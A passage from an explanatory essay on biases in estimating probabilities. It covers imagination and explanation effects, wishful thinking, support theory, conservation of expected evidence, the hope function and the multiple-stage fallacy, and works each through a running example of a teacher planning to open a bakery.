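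Imagining an unwelcome event also makes it seem likelier. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) describes a study in which people who imagined either winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Presumably few of them wanted to be arrested, so imagining can raise an estimate without wishful thinking.

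The effect can be large when people have to explain an outcome. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, told students about one successful firefighter and one unsuccessful one, including how each had answered four questions about taking risks. Both had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so their answers gave no reason to link risk-taking with success or failure. Some students then had to explain why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones. The first group estimated a correlation of 0.65 between risk-taking and success, the second group estimated −0.17, and students who explained nothing estimated 0.32.

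The usual explanation for why imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier is that people judge likelihood partly by how easily something comes to mind (the availability heuristic). *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991), a review of the experiments, proposes a more specific explanation. To explain or imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. Koehler argues that this assumption changes what information they look for and how they interpret it, and leads them to neglect the alternatives. If so, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true should raise their confidence in it.

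Backchaining is such a task, because the teacher has to suppose that she owns the bakery before she can work backward from that. Koehler's review therefore gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that attention can lead to belief. It doesn't support his phrase "more than halfway", because the people in these experiments raised their estimates without becoming convinced.

When something is hard to imagine, trying to imagine it can make it seem less likely. In Sherman's experiment, students read about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others read about vague or hidden ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine having the hard-to-picture version rated their chances of catching it lower than students who only read about it did.

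So a planner who gets stuck working back from a target may lower her estimate of how likely it is. That is reasonable if she got stuck because there is no feasible route to the target, but less so if she just knows little about the subject, as the teacher does about commercial leases.

A higher estimate is sometimes right, because imagining a future can make it likelier. Sherman and colleagues also describe homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television and were later more likely to subscribe. If picturing the bakery gets the teacher to sign up for the evening course, her chances have improved, but she would be wrong to raise her estimate if she pictured it and then did nothing.

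### More detail and more probability

A detailed story can seem likelier than a simpler one, even though the simpler one must be true whenever the detailed one is. In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together.

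This can't be right, because every future with both events is also a future with a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called the error the conjunction fallacy. Adding the invasion makes the prediction less probable, but it also supplies a reason for the suspension, which forecasters who heard only about a suspension may not have thought of. Some critics of other conjunction experiments say that participants read the shorter option as excluding the longer one, as if "suspension" meant "suspension without an invasion". That is less plausible here, since no forecaster saw both options.

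The teacher could make the same error with her riverside bakery, which is much less likely than a bakery of any kind. If she also imagines a retiring baker offering her the shop, she has a story about how it could happen, and this more detailed future may seem likelier to her than owning any bakery did.

Tversky and Derek Koehler explained a related error in 1994 with what they called support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description gets a certain amount of support, meaning roughly how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

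P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. Splitting a description into parts tends to increase its total support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. For example, Tversky and Koehler asked students about the causes of death in the United States. On average, one group said that 58% of deaths were due to natural causes. Another group gave separate figures for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%), which add up to 73%.

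Suppose the teacher compares the bakery, which has a support of 1 in made-up units, with "something else", which has a support of 4. She will put the bakery at 20%. If she then splits "something else" into staying at her school, moving to another one, leaving to look after a parent and so on, its support might rise to 9, and the bakery would fall to 10%. If she had instead listed several ways of getting a bakery, its share would have gone up, though her prospects are the same in both cases.

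Splitting doesn't always raise an estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that splitting could lower the estimate if the examples were unusual, such as less common diseases. In thirteen experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people thought an outcome less likely when they learned the probabilities of the separate pathways to it. Each pathway is less probable than the outcome, and the small numbers seem to lower the estimate. A backchainer may therefore be too confident if she only describes her routes, and not confident enough if she puts a probability on each.

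Imagining a future can make it seem likelier to experts too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists on Canada and Japan worked through scenarios for those countries' futures. They raised their probabilities for so many scenarios that the totals came to well over 100%. Specialists who drew on many different ideas, whom Tetlock calls foxes, were more affected than "hedgehogs", who relied on one big idea. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but they also found it easier to see how almost anything might happen. The exercises didn't make the forecasts more accurate.

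This raises a concern about both methods. The specialists' estimates went up even though they were exploring several possible futures, as scenario planners recommend, rather than working back from ones they wanted.

### Wanting an outcome

The social psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the evidence in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) and concluded that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find a reasonable justification. For example, people judge a test less valid after doing badly on it, and find research less convincing if it implies that something bad will happen to them.

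Predictions may be different from other judgments because events can prove them wrong. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that nobody is likely to check whether a test was unfair, whereas someone who predicts that her team will win finds out after the game. She may also keep her expectations low to avoid disappointment.

Evidence that people expect what they want doesn't show that wanting an outcome makes it seem likelier. Before the 1932 presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Herbert Hoover's expected their own candidate to win. But some voters may have come to prefer a candidate because he seemed likely to win, and others may have read newspapers that both praised him and predicted his victory. Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which researchers varied how desirable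 an outcome was. They also excluded outcomes that participants could influence, since a runner who wants to win will train harder and is right to expect a better result.

Most of these experiments used games of chance. In a 1951 study by Rose Marks, children drew from packs in which one card in ten was a picture card. Almost half of them expected to draw a picture card when it would win them a point, but none did when it would lose them a point. Adults who played a similar game two years later were much less affected, expecting the marked card 61% of the time when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

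The table gives the combined results, leaving out the study of children.

| What participants had to give | Samples | People | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction in a game of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| A probability or level of confidence in a game of chance | 9 | 286 | None detectable (0.01 standard deviations) |
| A probability in a more natural setting | 5 | 409 | Small (0.20 standard deviations) |

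An odds ratio of 2.26 means that if 40% of people predict a card when it would cost them money, about 60% will predict it when it would win them money. Yet when people had to give a probability, wanting the outcome made no difference on average. One likely reason is that a prediction forces people to choose. Someone who knows that half the cards are marked has no reason to say yes rather than no, so she may as well give the answer she hopes is right. The effect on predictions did tend to be largest when half the cards were marked, though the difference between probabilities wasn't statistically significant.

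Results also vary a lot around the average of zero. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu, who called wishful thinking "elusive", ran four experiments in which participants could win money if a particular colour came up. Two showed no significant effect, and in the other two, people gave the colour they wanted a slightly lower probability. By contrast, in a 1998 study where people could win a hamburger by picking the winning card out of ten, hungry participants were more confident of picking it.

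People may not want a small cash prize very much. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) therefore studied American football fans, who often care a great deal about the outcome. Before each week of the 2008 season, the fans predicted the winner and margin of every game, and they earned more for accurate predictions. The analysis covers the 386 people who completed at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys.

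The fans predicted a win for their favourite teams 69% of the time, but those teams won exactly half their games on average. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team to win if it was their favourite. After adjusting for the bookmakers' odds, the quality of the team and how well the fan knew it, the difference was still 16 points. The fans were also more optimistic in weeks when they wanted the win more.

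With experience, they got better at telling which games their team would win and which it would lose, but they were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. A forecaster can get better at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones without becoming less optimistic, just as someone can correctly predict which days will be warmer and still overestimate every day's temperature by ten degrees.

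Massey and colleagues found that when a team had a 30% chance of winning a game, about half its fans predicted a win. They say such games became "50/50 propositions" in the eyes of fans, which overstates the result a little, because a fan may pick her team out of loyalty without thinking it has a better than even chance. The predicted margins showed the same bias, though, so fans weren't only breaking ties in their team's favor. Simmons and Massey (2012) also found that fans stayed optimistic when the rewards for accuracy were large, including fans whose answers to later questions suggested they believed their predictions.

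The studies in natural settings are probably more relevant to planners than the card games. A deck with three marked cards in ten leaves little room for interpretation, and Kunda's account implies that people need some room to believe what they want. The fans' bias was largest when a game looked close. The teacher wants the bakery badly and has no known odds to work from, so she is more like a fan than a card player. But the average effect on stated probabilities in natural settings was small, and it came from only five samples.

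### Good news and bad news

Wanting something could also affect how people respond to evidence. In 2011, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan asked 19 volunteers to estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, such as cancer. They then told them how common each one was and asked for new estimates. The volunteers changed their estimates more when the news was good. Someone who had put her risk at 40% and learned that the average was 30% might go down almost to 30%, while someone who had started at 10% might go up by only a few points.

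Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the method can produce this pattern without any bias. Suppose a woman thinks that the average risk of a disease is 40% and that her own is only 10%, because nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the average is 30%. Researchers using the method would count this as bad news because 30% is higher than 10%, but for her it is good news because the disease is rarer than she thought. Her own odds were one-sixth of the average odds (1 to 9, against 2 to 3). If she keeps that ratio, her new odds are one-sixth of 3 to 7, or 1 to 14. Her estimate should therefore fall to about 7%, and the researchers would record her as having ignored bad news.

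Shah and colleagues showed with simulations that unbiased people could appear optimistic in this way. They also ran five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 with three further tests and reported that the bias was still there. In 2022 Jason Burton and colleagues, including some of the earlier critics, found the same lopsided updating for life events that people regarded as neither good nor bad, so the pattern is poor evidence that wanting an outcome makes it seem likelier.

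The dispute continues, and the original method can't settle it. So we don't know whether the teacher would take the number of new bakeries that close within five years less seriously than an encouraging figure.

### Does working backward cause wishful thinking?

These experiments mostly compare people who want or imagine different things. A LessWrong post, *Backchaining causes wishful thinking*, makes the bolder claim that wishful thinking comes from the way the mind plans.

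The argument begins with how animals learn to reach goals. They first learn what usually comes just before a reward, then what comes before that, and so on. To plan, they look for an action to meet each precondition of the next action. They don't need to look for everything that could go wrong, because actions are fairly reliable and failures are soon obvious. In the post's example, an animal that pushes a stick into a termite mound and gets no termites can try another stick.

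The post then proposes that believing something is also an action, and that people build chains of reasoning with the same machinery they use for plans. When a plan needs a certain belief, the mind looks for one thing that makes the belief plausible and moves on, without searching for anything that would refute it. Unlike a problem with the termite stick, a false belief may go unnoticed for years.

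For example, the teacher's plan requires affordable premises. She remembers an empty shop near the station, counts that step as done and starts thinking about ovens. She doesn't ask why the shop is empty. Even if each step she accepts this way is slightly more likely than not, the whole plan may be very unlikely to succeed.

The post gives a good description of a mistake planners make, but much of its explanation is conjecture. Good evidence supports the claim that the brain's dopamine system learns in roughly the way the post describes. But the post cites no experiment showing that reasoning uses the same machinery, or that evolution put belief into an older planning system. Its opening says only that wishful thinking "may be" a result of this.

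Wishful thinking also doesn't explain why people worry, often about unlikely things. They wouldn't worry much if they searched only for pleasant beliefs. Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier even when nobody wants it, so people can look for support and neglect objections without wanting the outcome. Koehler's account covers both cases with fewer assumptions.

One part of the evidence fits the post, which implies that wishful thinking should be worse when people have to construct a chain of beliefs than when they can read the probability off a deck of cards. The football fans were more biased than most of the card players. But Kunda's theory also implies this difference, and the fans were predicting next week's games from the season so far, which is closer to forward-chaining than to planning.

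### Whether forward-chainers escape

According to the post, a forward-chaining planner wouldn't have this bias, but it probably wouldn't get anything done either, because it would have too many possibilities to search. A computer program that starts from known facts and has no preferences may well avoid the bias, but a person who starts from the present still knows what she wants, so it may still affect her.

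The teacher still has to imagine and explain. If she spends an evening describing her future as head of department, the experiments suggest that this future will come to seem likelier too. The students who explained a link between taking risks and firefighting had no goal to work back from.

Starting with probability also carries a risk, because people may come to like whatever they expect. Before the 2000 presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable the more likely it seemed, even when the candidate was from the other party. A forward-chainer who decides that she will probably still be teaching at forty, and only then asks how good that would be, may rate it too highly even if her probabilities are accurate.

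She may also favour the existing arrangement just because it exists. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser reported in 1988 that people chose an option more often when the question presented it as the status quo. This suggests that a planner who starts from her present life will be slow to change it, but the experiment was about choices, so it doesn't show that people overestimate how long things will stay the same.

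People also get attached to their own forecasts. Tetlock found that experts whose predictions had failed often said they had been almost right, or that the event would still happen later. The effect of explaining a theory can also last. Hirt and Markman mention an earlier study in which people who had explained a theory remained more confident in it a week later.

Finally, starting from the present can direct attention to whatever is easiest to work on. *Optimistic assumptions longterm planning and cope* describes this happening in Baba Is You, a puzzle game. Some objects in a level were easy to move and seemed to open up new options, but they often had nothing to do with the solution. Starting from the end was often faster. This is one person's experience with puzzles designed to mislead, so it is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in a career.

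### Does the order change the answer?

Ebert, Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Forecasting and Backcasting*, ran experiments that varied the order in which people considered the same information. They asked people to predict how they would feel some time after an event. Before making this prediction, "forecasters" rated how they would feel when the event happened, while "backcasters" rated how they would feel in general at the later date. Backcasting here means thinking about the later date first, whether or not anyone wants what happens then.

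In the first study, 99 students imagined winning $1,000 to spend on their car. Backcasters predicted that their happiness a week or two later would be 7.73 on a scale from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy), while forecasters predicted 6.85. In the second study, the event was a $1,000 repair bill, and backcasters expected to be less happy than forecasters (4.46 compared with 5.16). So starting from the future made people expect both the good event and the bad one to affect their happiness more.

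Backcasters also took more notice of what the later date would be like. In a third study, with 239 students, backcasters expected to be happier if the date fell on a Saturday rather than a Monday, but the day made no significant difference to forecasters' predictions. In a fourth study, people who got no instructions about the order made predictions much like the backcasters'.

These studies measured predicted feelings, not probabilities, and didn't check how the students felt later. Ebert and colleagues think that someone who starts from the future may exaggerate how much she will still care about an event by then, while someone who starts from the event may forget what else will be going on. If the finding carries over to larger decisions, the order could affect how valuable a target seems. The teacher might expect the bakery to change her happiness more if she thought about being forty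 and then added the bakery than if she began by picturing the opening day.

None of these experiments compared people who judged a future's desirability before its probability with people who judged its probability first. In the football study, half the fans were asked each week how much they wanted their team to win, and this made them no more optimistic than the other half. But this is weak evidence about the effect of order, because they answered after making that week's predictions and already knew which team they wanted to win.

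A proper test would give each group of participants the same description of a situation they couldn't influence. One group would rate how good each outcome would be and then estimate the probabilities, and a second would do this in reverse order. A third could work back in detail from the best outcome. The researchers would then wait to see what happened. Without the third group, the experiment would test only the effect of the order of two questions, which is a small part of backchaining.

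### What reduces the effects

The best-supported remedy is to explain how a different outcome could happen. Hirt and Markman tested this on 115 baseball followers in the early summer of 1993. Participants read about the seven teams competing in one division of the National League. Some then explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some of those also explained how another team might. Everyone estimated the Expos' chances.

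| What participants explained | Estimated chance that the Expos would win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a St. Louis Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Chicago Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Florida Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining an Expos win raised the estimate as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 would have, or nearly one and a half bits. If the teacher's odds moved by the same ratio, a 10% chance of the bakery would turn into 22% without her learning anything new. (The ratio may well be different for outcomes that start out unlikely.)

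Explaining how a plausible rival might succeed removed the whole effect. Doing the same for the Marlins didn't help, because they were a new team that nobody expected to do well. A planner who compares her target only with implausible alternatives may therefore think she has considered other possibilities and be no better off. For example, explaining how she might become an astronaut would do the teacher little good.

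The alternative can be similar to the target and still correct people's estimates. In another of the experiments, students read about two school football teams and explained why one might win narrowly. Then explaining why the same team might win easily was enough to bring their estimates back to normal. Giving a second explanation seems to remind people that several outcomes are possible.

Estimates that return to normal can still be inaccurate. Even the people who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, though on average they ranked them slightly behind Philadelphia. Philadelphia won the division, and the Expos came second. One possible reason for the high estimate, according to support theory, is that the question named the Expos but lumped the other six teams together. So it also helps to list the rivals separately and make the probabilities add up to 100%. Tetlock's specialists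 considered plenty of alternatives but still went wrong because they raised one estimate without lowering the others.

Arguing against one's own answer can help too. People are often overconfident. In studies before 1980, answers that people had called absolutely certain were wrong about 20% of the time. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people judged their chances of being right more accurately after writing down reasons why their answer might be wrong. For the teacher, this would mean asking why the shop near the station is empty before she thinks about ovens.

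People who know the subject are somewhat less affected. Among people who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball thought that win less likely. Encouraging accuracy had little clear effect. In the games of chance that Krizan and Windschitl reviewed, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.09 when researchers stressed or rewarded accuracy and by 2.31 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

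There is better evidence for the remedies for the effect of imagining a future than for the remedies for the effect of wanting one. Explaining a rival outcome worked for people who mostly had no stake in the result, and it might do less for someone who has wanted a bakery since she was twelve. She could explain how she might end up as head of department and still not believe it. This is the best reason for getting her probabilities from somebody else, provided she asks about the rival futures as well as the bakery. An outsider who hears only the bakery plan would be in the same position as the people who explained only the Expos.

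## How should the probability of an unlikely target be revised?

Even if the teacher gets her probability from someone else, she still has to decide how to change it as she learns more. Suppose she now wants to open a bakery within two years, and a retired baker says there is a 2% chance that this is attainable, meaning that some route would work if she took it. She spends a weekend looking for a route and comes up with a convincing story involving the empty shop near the station, a loan from her brother and Saturday shifts at a friend's bakery. How much should she change the 2% estimate?

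How much to revise the probability depends on how often she would come up with a convincing story in a weekend like this if the target were attainable, and how often she would if it weren't. Suppose the figures are 90% and 60%. The second figure is high because she is resourceful, wants the bakery, and will keep reworking the story until it is convincing.

Among 1,000 teachers in her position, the target would be attainable for 20, and 18 of those would find a convincing story by the end of the weekend. Of the 980 for whom it isn't attainable, 588 would also find one. So 606 teachers would have a convincing story, but the target would be attainable for only 18 of them, or about 3%. Of the 394 who found no story, it would be attainable for 2, or about 0.5%.

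The story has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (90% divided by 60%), or a little over half a bit of evidence for the target. Finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 (10% divided by 40%), or two bits against it. The weekend can therefore lower her estimate much more than it can raise it.

If she treated the story as ten-to-one evidence, she would multiply her odds of 2 to 98 by ten and reach a probability of 17%. The story would justify that increase only if just 9% of teachers with unattainable targets could come up with one like it. Even a convincing story is weak evidence if a determined search would have found one for an unattainable target too.

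She can get stronger evidence by making the test harder to pass. Suppose she shows her story to the retired baker, who looks for holes in it. If 80% of attainable targets survive both the search and his questions, but only 10% of unattainable ones do, surviving has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the target's probability to 14%.

People seem to handle evidence of this strength fairly well when they know how strong it is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. Participants treated very weak signals as if they were twice as strong as they were, and underestimated strong ones. They showed no clear bias for signals with likelihood ratios between 1.5 and 2. The teacher's story is at the bottom of that range,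 but nobody has told her how strong it is. If she thinks only 9% of unattainable targets would produce such a story, she will reach 17% even if her arithmetic is correct.

When participants could pay for signals, they also bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A planner with the same habit would spend a second weekend on another story instead of paying an accountant to review the first.

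### Why the average stays at 2%

Before the weekend, the teacher has about a 61% chance of ending up at 3% and a 39% chance of ending up at 0.5%. The average, weighted by those chances, is still 2%. Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). If H is the claim and E is the evidence, then

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The left-hand side is what she believes now, and the right-hand side is the average of what she will believe afterwards. If she planned to raise her probability to 17% if she found a story and lower it to 0.5% if she didn't, the average would be over 10%, so just deciding to spend the weekend searching would make her consider the bakery five times as likely.

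Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The judges took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they took a good life as proof too, because witches try to seem virtuous. A bad life could only be evidence against the accused if a good one counted in her favour. A planner makes the same mistake if she takes a convincing route as a sign that her target is attainable, and the lack of one as a sign that she should look harder.

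Evidence is still useful under this rule, because it tends to move people towards the truth. They just can't count on it moving them in a particular direction when they don't know what the truth is. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* describes two rival models that start out equally credible. After the data come in, a model's probability averages 60% if it is true and 40% if its rival is true. In the bakery example, the target's probability after the weekend averages 2.7% if the target is attainable and just under 2% if it isn't, so one weekend's search tells her very little.

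Yudkowsky's rule is about a fixed claim, such as whether a route exists, but whether the teacher will own a bakery also depends on her effort. She earlier estimated her chances at one in a thousand without that effort and one in ten with it, so a 30% chance that she'll make the effort gives about 3% overall. Signing up for the course in earnest might then raise her chances to 10%. That rise is legitimate, and it is balanced by the possible fall to 0.1% if she never gets round to signing up.

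### Revisions you can see coming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that each time a company released a better AI system, many people became much more worried that AI would cause a catastrophe, including some who had expected the system to be about that good. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), he argues that people who can foresee such a change of mind should make it now.

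This doesn't apply to every change they can foresee. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper should expect to become surer. She can't make that change in advance, because there is a 1% chance that the newspaper will reduce her confidence to zero. The average change has to be zero, even when the most likely change is an increase.

Carlsmith also gives an example of a mistake. Someone is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But the model doesn't exist yet and she doesn't feel frightened, so she says 10%.

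He thinks he did something like this himself. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of about 8% if somebody did build it. When he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be much more scared than an 8% risk would suggest. He more than doubled his estimate soon after.

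Hopes work the same way. Suppose the teacher can't open a bakery without passing the evening course, and she has an 80% chance of passing. Passing should raise her estimated chance of opening the bakery from 2% to 2.5%. If she knows that she'll feel she has a 20% chance once she passes, her estimates are inconsistent. Either 20% will be too high, or her estimate should already be 16%.

The teacher can't use conservation of expected evidence to work out which number is wrong. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more, but he makes an exception for known biases. For example, someone who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate today because of that. The teacher's excitement about her certificate may be more like this fear than like new information.

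The rule also means that a credence should never have more than a 1 in x chance of becoming x times as large. If the teacher's credence is 2%, she should think it has at most a 50% chance of reaching 4%, a 20% chance of reaching 10%, and a 4% chance of reaching 50%. If it had more than a 4% chance of reaching 50%, those cases alone would bring her average future credence above 2%.

Most unlikely things don't happen, so a low estimate should usually drift downwards as evidence comes in. Carlsmith gives an exception from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. After one mile, you will pass a sign only if there is no waterfall. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your chance of dying is therefore 8% now. It will probably rise to 10% when you see no sign, even though you will probably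 survive.

This happens in plans with easy early stages. The teacher passes the course, then finds a kitchen job, and her estimate rises a little each time, even if the plan will most likely fail when she looks for premises. A rising estimate is therefore weak evidence that her first estimate was too low.

In practice, estimates seem to move too much when the outcome is still far off. Augenblick and his colleagues examined more than 5 million transactions in a sports betting market and about 4 million daily prices of stock-index options. Prices moved more than the information justified well before the outcome, and too little close to it. Someone with a ten-year target will get years of weak news, so she may do better to review her estimate once a year than after every encouraging conversation.

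Carlsmith warns against taking the mathematics too seriously. He imagines someone pestered into giving a probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. The 1 in x limit implies she should have been almost certain she would never raise her estimate so much, but she made up both numbers. People who realise an old estimate was careless should say "oops" and replace it, without worrying whether they have seen enough evidence to justify the change.

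### Empty drawers

Planners who try one route after another face a puzzle that Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) put to students in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. You are looking for a letter, and there is an 80% chance that your assistant put it in one of your desk's eight drawers, each equally likely. As you open the drawers one by one and find nothing, what happens to the chance that the letter is in the next drawer, and to the chance that it is in the desk at all?

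| Empty drawers so far | Chance it is in the next drawer | Chance it is in the desk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer makes the next one more likely to hold the letter, but makes the desk as a whole less likely to. The 20% chance that the letter is somewhere else can be represented by two locked drawers alongside the eight that open, with the letter equally likely to be in any of the ten. After you find seven drawers empty, three remain, and you can open only one of them. The chance that it holds the letter has risen from 10% to one in three, while the chance that the letter is in any of the eight drawers that open has fallen from 80% to one in three.

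Falk and her colleagues tested 61 university and high-school students on this puzzle and a similar one about waiting for a bus. Only 12 got the direction of both changes right, and nobody got all the numbers right on either puzzle. About two-thirds of the answers kept one of the probabilities fixed. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!"

The version with locked drawers helped a lot. A third of the students in one group solved it, and more than half of the answers in another group were correct. But nobody in either group then solved the bus puzzle, which has the same structure.

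The teacher might have eight possible ways to raise money for her bakery and an 80% chance that one of them will work. After seven refusals, the eighth has a better chance than the first did. But she is not getting closer to a bakery, because the chance that she will raise the money at all has dropped from 80% to 33%. She can use the chance for the next attempt to decide whether to make it, and the overall chance to decide whether to hand in her notice at school.

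Someone who is certain that a route exists stays certain however many searches fail. In a story that Falk and her colleagues discuss, Sherlock Holmes deduces that a pearl is inside one of six plaster busts. As people smash the busts without finding it, he grows more confident about each one that remains, until he is sure of the last. If he had given his theory a 50% chance at the start, then after five empty busts the chance of finding the pearl in the sixth would have been one in seven.

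The next attempt is more promising than the last only if the attempts were about equally good to begin with, and most people try their best idea first. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the letter is in the top drawer, 20% that it is in the second, 10% for each of two others, and 20% that it isn't in the desk. If the top drawer is empty, the second has a 33% chance, which is still less than the top drawer's 40%. If the second is empty too, the third has a 25% chance. A planner who tries her best routes first can't count on the next one being better than the last.

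Waiting works like searching. In one of the chapter's examples, a geneticist's dean had said he might telephone between ten and eleven. By half past ten, the geneticist rightly thought the call less likely to come at all, but he was also right to be more reluctant to put another bottle of fruit flies to sleep for inspection, in case the call interrupted him and they woke up. *Hope function*, a LessWrong post about the chapter, points out that many forecasting problems have this form. If the teacher expects a shop to become vacant before she is forty, each year without a vacancy should make her less confident that one will come, and also more ready to act if it does.

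### Multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate a plan's chances is to multiply the chances of its steps, as with the six-step story earlier. If the bakery takes seven steps at 80% each, the plan has a 21% chance. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and longer plans add more terms. The rule is always true, so mistakes come from the list of steps or from the numbers.

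Vivid plans tend to list few steps. The teacher can easily picture signing a lease, learning the trade and opening the doors. If she gives each step an 80% chance, multiplying them gives the plan a 51% chance. She hasn't pictured the landlord agreeing to an extractor fan, the hygiene inspection, the insurance or the first slow winter, and leaving a step out is the same as treating it as certain. If each of those four also has an 80% chance, the plan's chance falls to 21%. Small errors in the estimates also compound, since the same seven steps at 90% each would give 48%.

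In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns of the opposite mistake. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave each a 50% chance, for about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

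Yudkowsky thinks that estimates like this are too low for three reasons. The most important is that people don't account for what they would learn from success at the early stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the fifth should be easier for him.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one would-be baker in ten is gifted and has a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, while the others have a 45% chance at each. About half of all would-be bakers pass the first stage. Applying that rate to all six stages gives about a 1.5% chance of passing them all, but the true figure is 6%, because most of the people who get to the end are gifted. Of those who pass the first four stages, 64% are gifted, and the group as a whole has a 59% chance of passing the last two. This correction is hard to make in advance because imagining that someone has passed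 four stages is much less convincing than seeing it happen.

People also overlook alternative routes. If the teacher gives the bank loan a 50% chance and treats it as essential, she halves her estimate of the plan's chances. But if her brother would lend her the money in half the cases where the bank refused, her chance of getting the money is 75%.

Finally, people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can make a plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps, since twenty steps at 80% come to about 1%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that readers who have learned about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this, because a figure like 90% looks reckless to them. Yet if the markets were right about Trump's last two stages, one had a chance of about 90% and the other about 80%.

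Listing alternatives can also make an estimate too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how someone could make an event look likely by naming many ways it could happen and giving each a moderate probability. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each would give the teacher a 65% chance of a bakery. But if all ten depend on her saving a deposit, they will mostly fail together, and her real chance could be close to 10%.

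Jeff Kaufman objected to the word "fallacy" after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of whether cryonics would work, that is, whether people could be preserved at very low temperatures and revived later. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities did assume that the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he had left out other routes because one seemed far more likely than the rest. Before people gave up the method, he wanted to see more examples of how it had performed.

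That seems fair, since Yudkowsky discusses only one checkable forecast and concedes that a low estimate of Trump's chances might not have been crazy. But a commenter pointed out that what Kaufman described is hard to do. By Kaufman's figures, the early stages of preserving someone had only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would improve the chances at nearly every later stage. Kaufman would have had to think this through for each of about 30 steps.

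A backchainer's estimate can be too high because her plan leaves out steps, or too low because it covers only one route. She can check the product of her step probabilities against an estimate made another way, such as the share of people with similar plans who succeeded. If the two are far apart, she may have missed a step or neglected a route. She can also imagine that the first four steps have gone well, estimate the chances of the remaining steps, and compare these with her original numbers.

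### How well people estimate small probabilities

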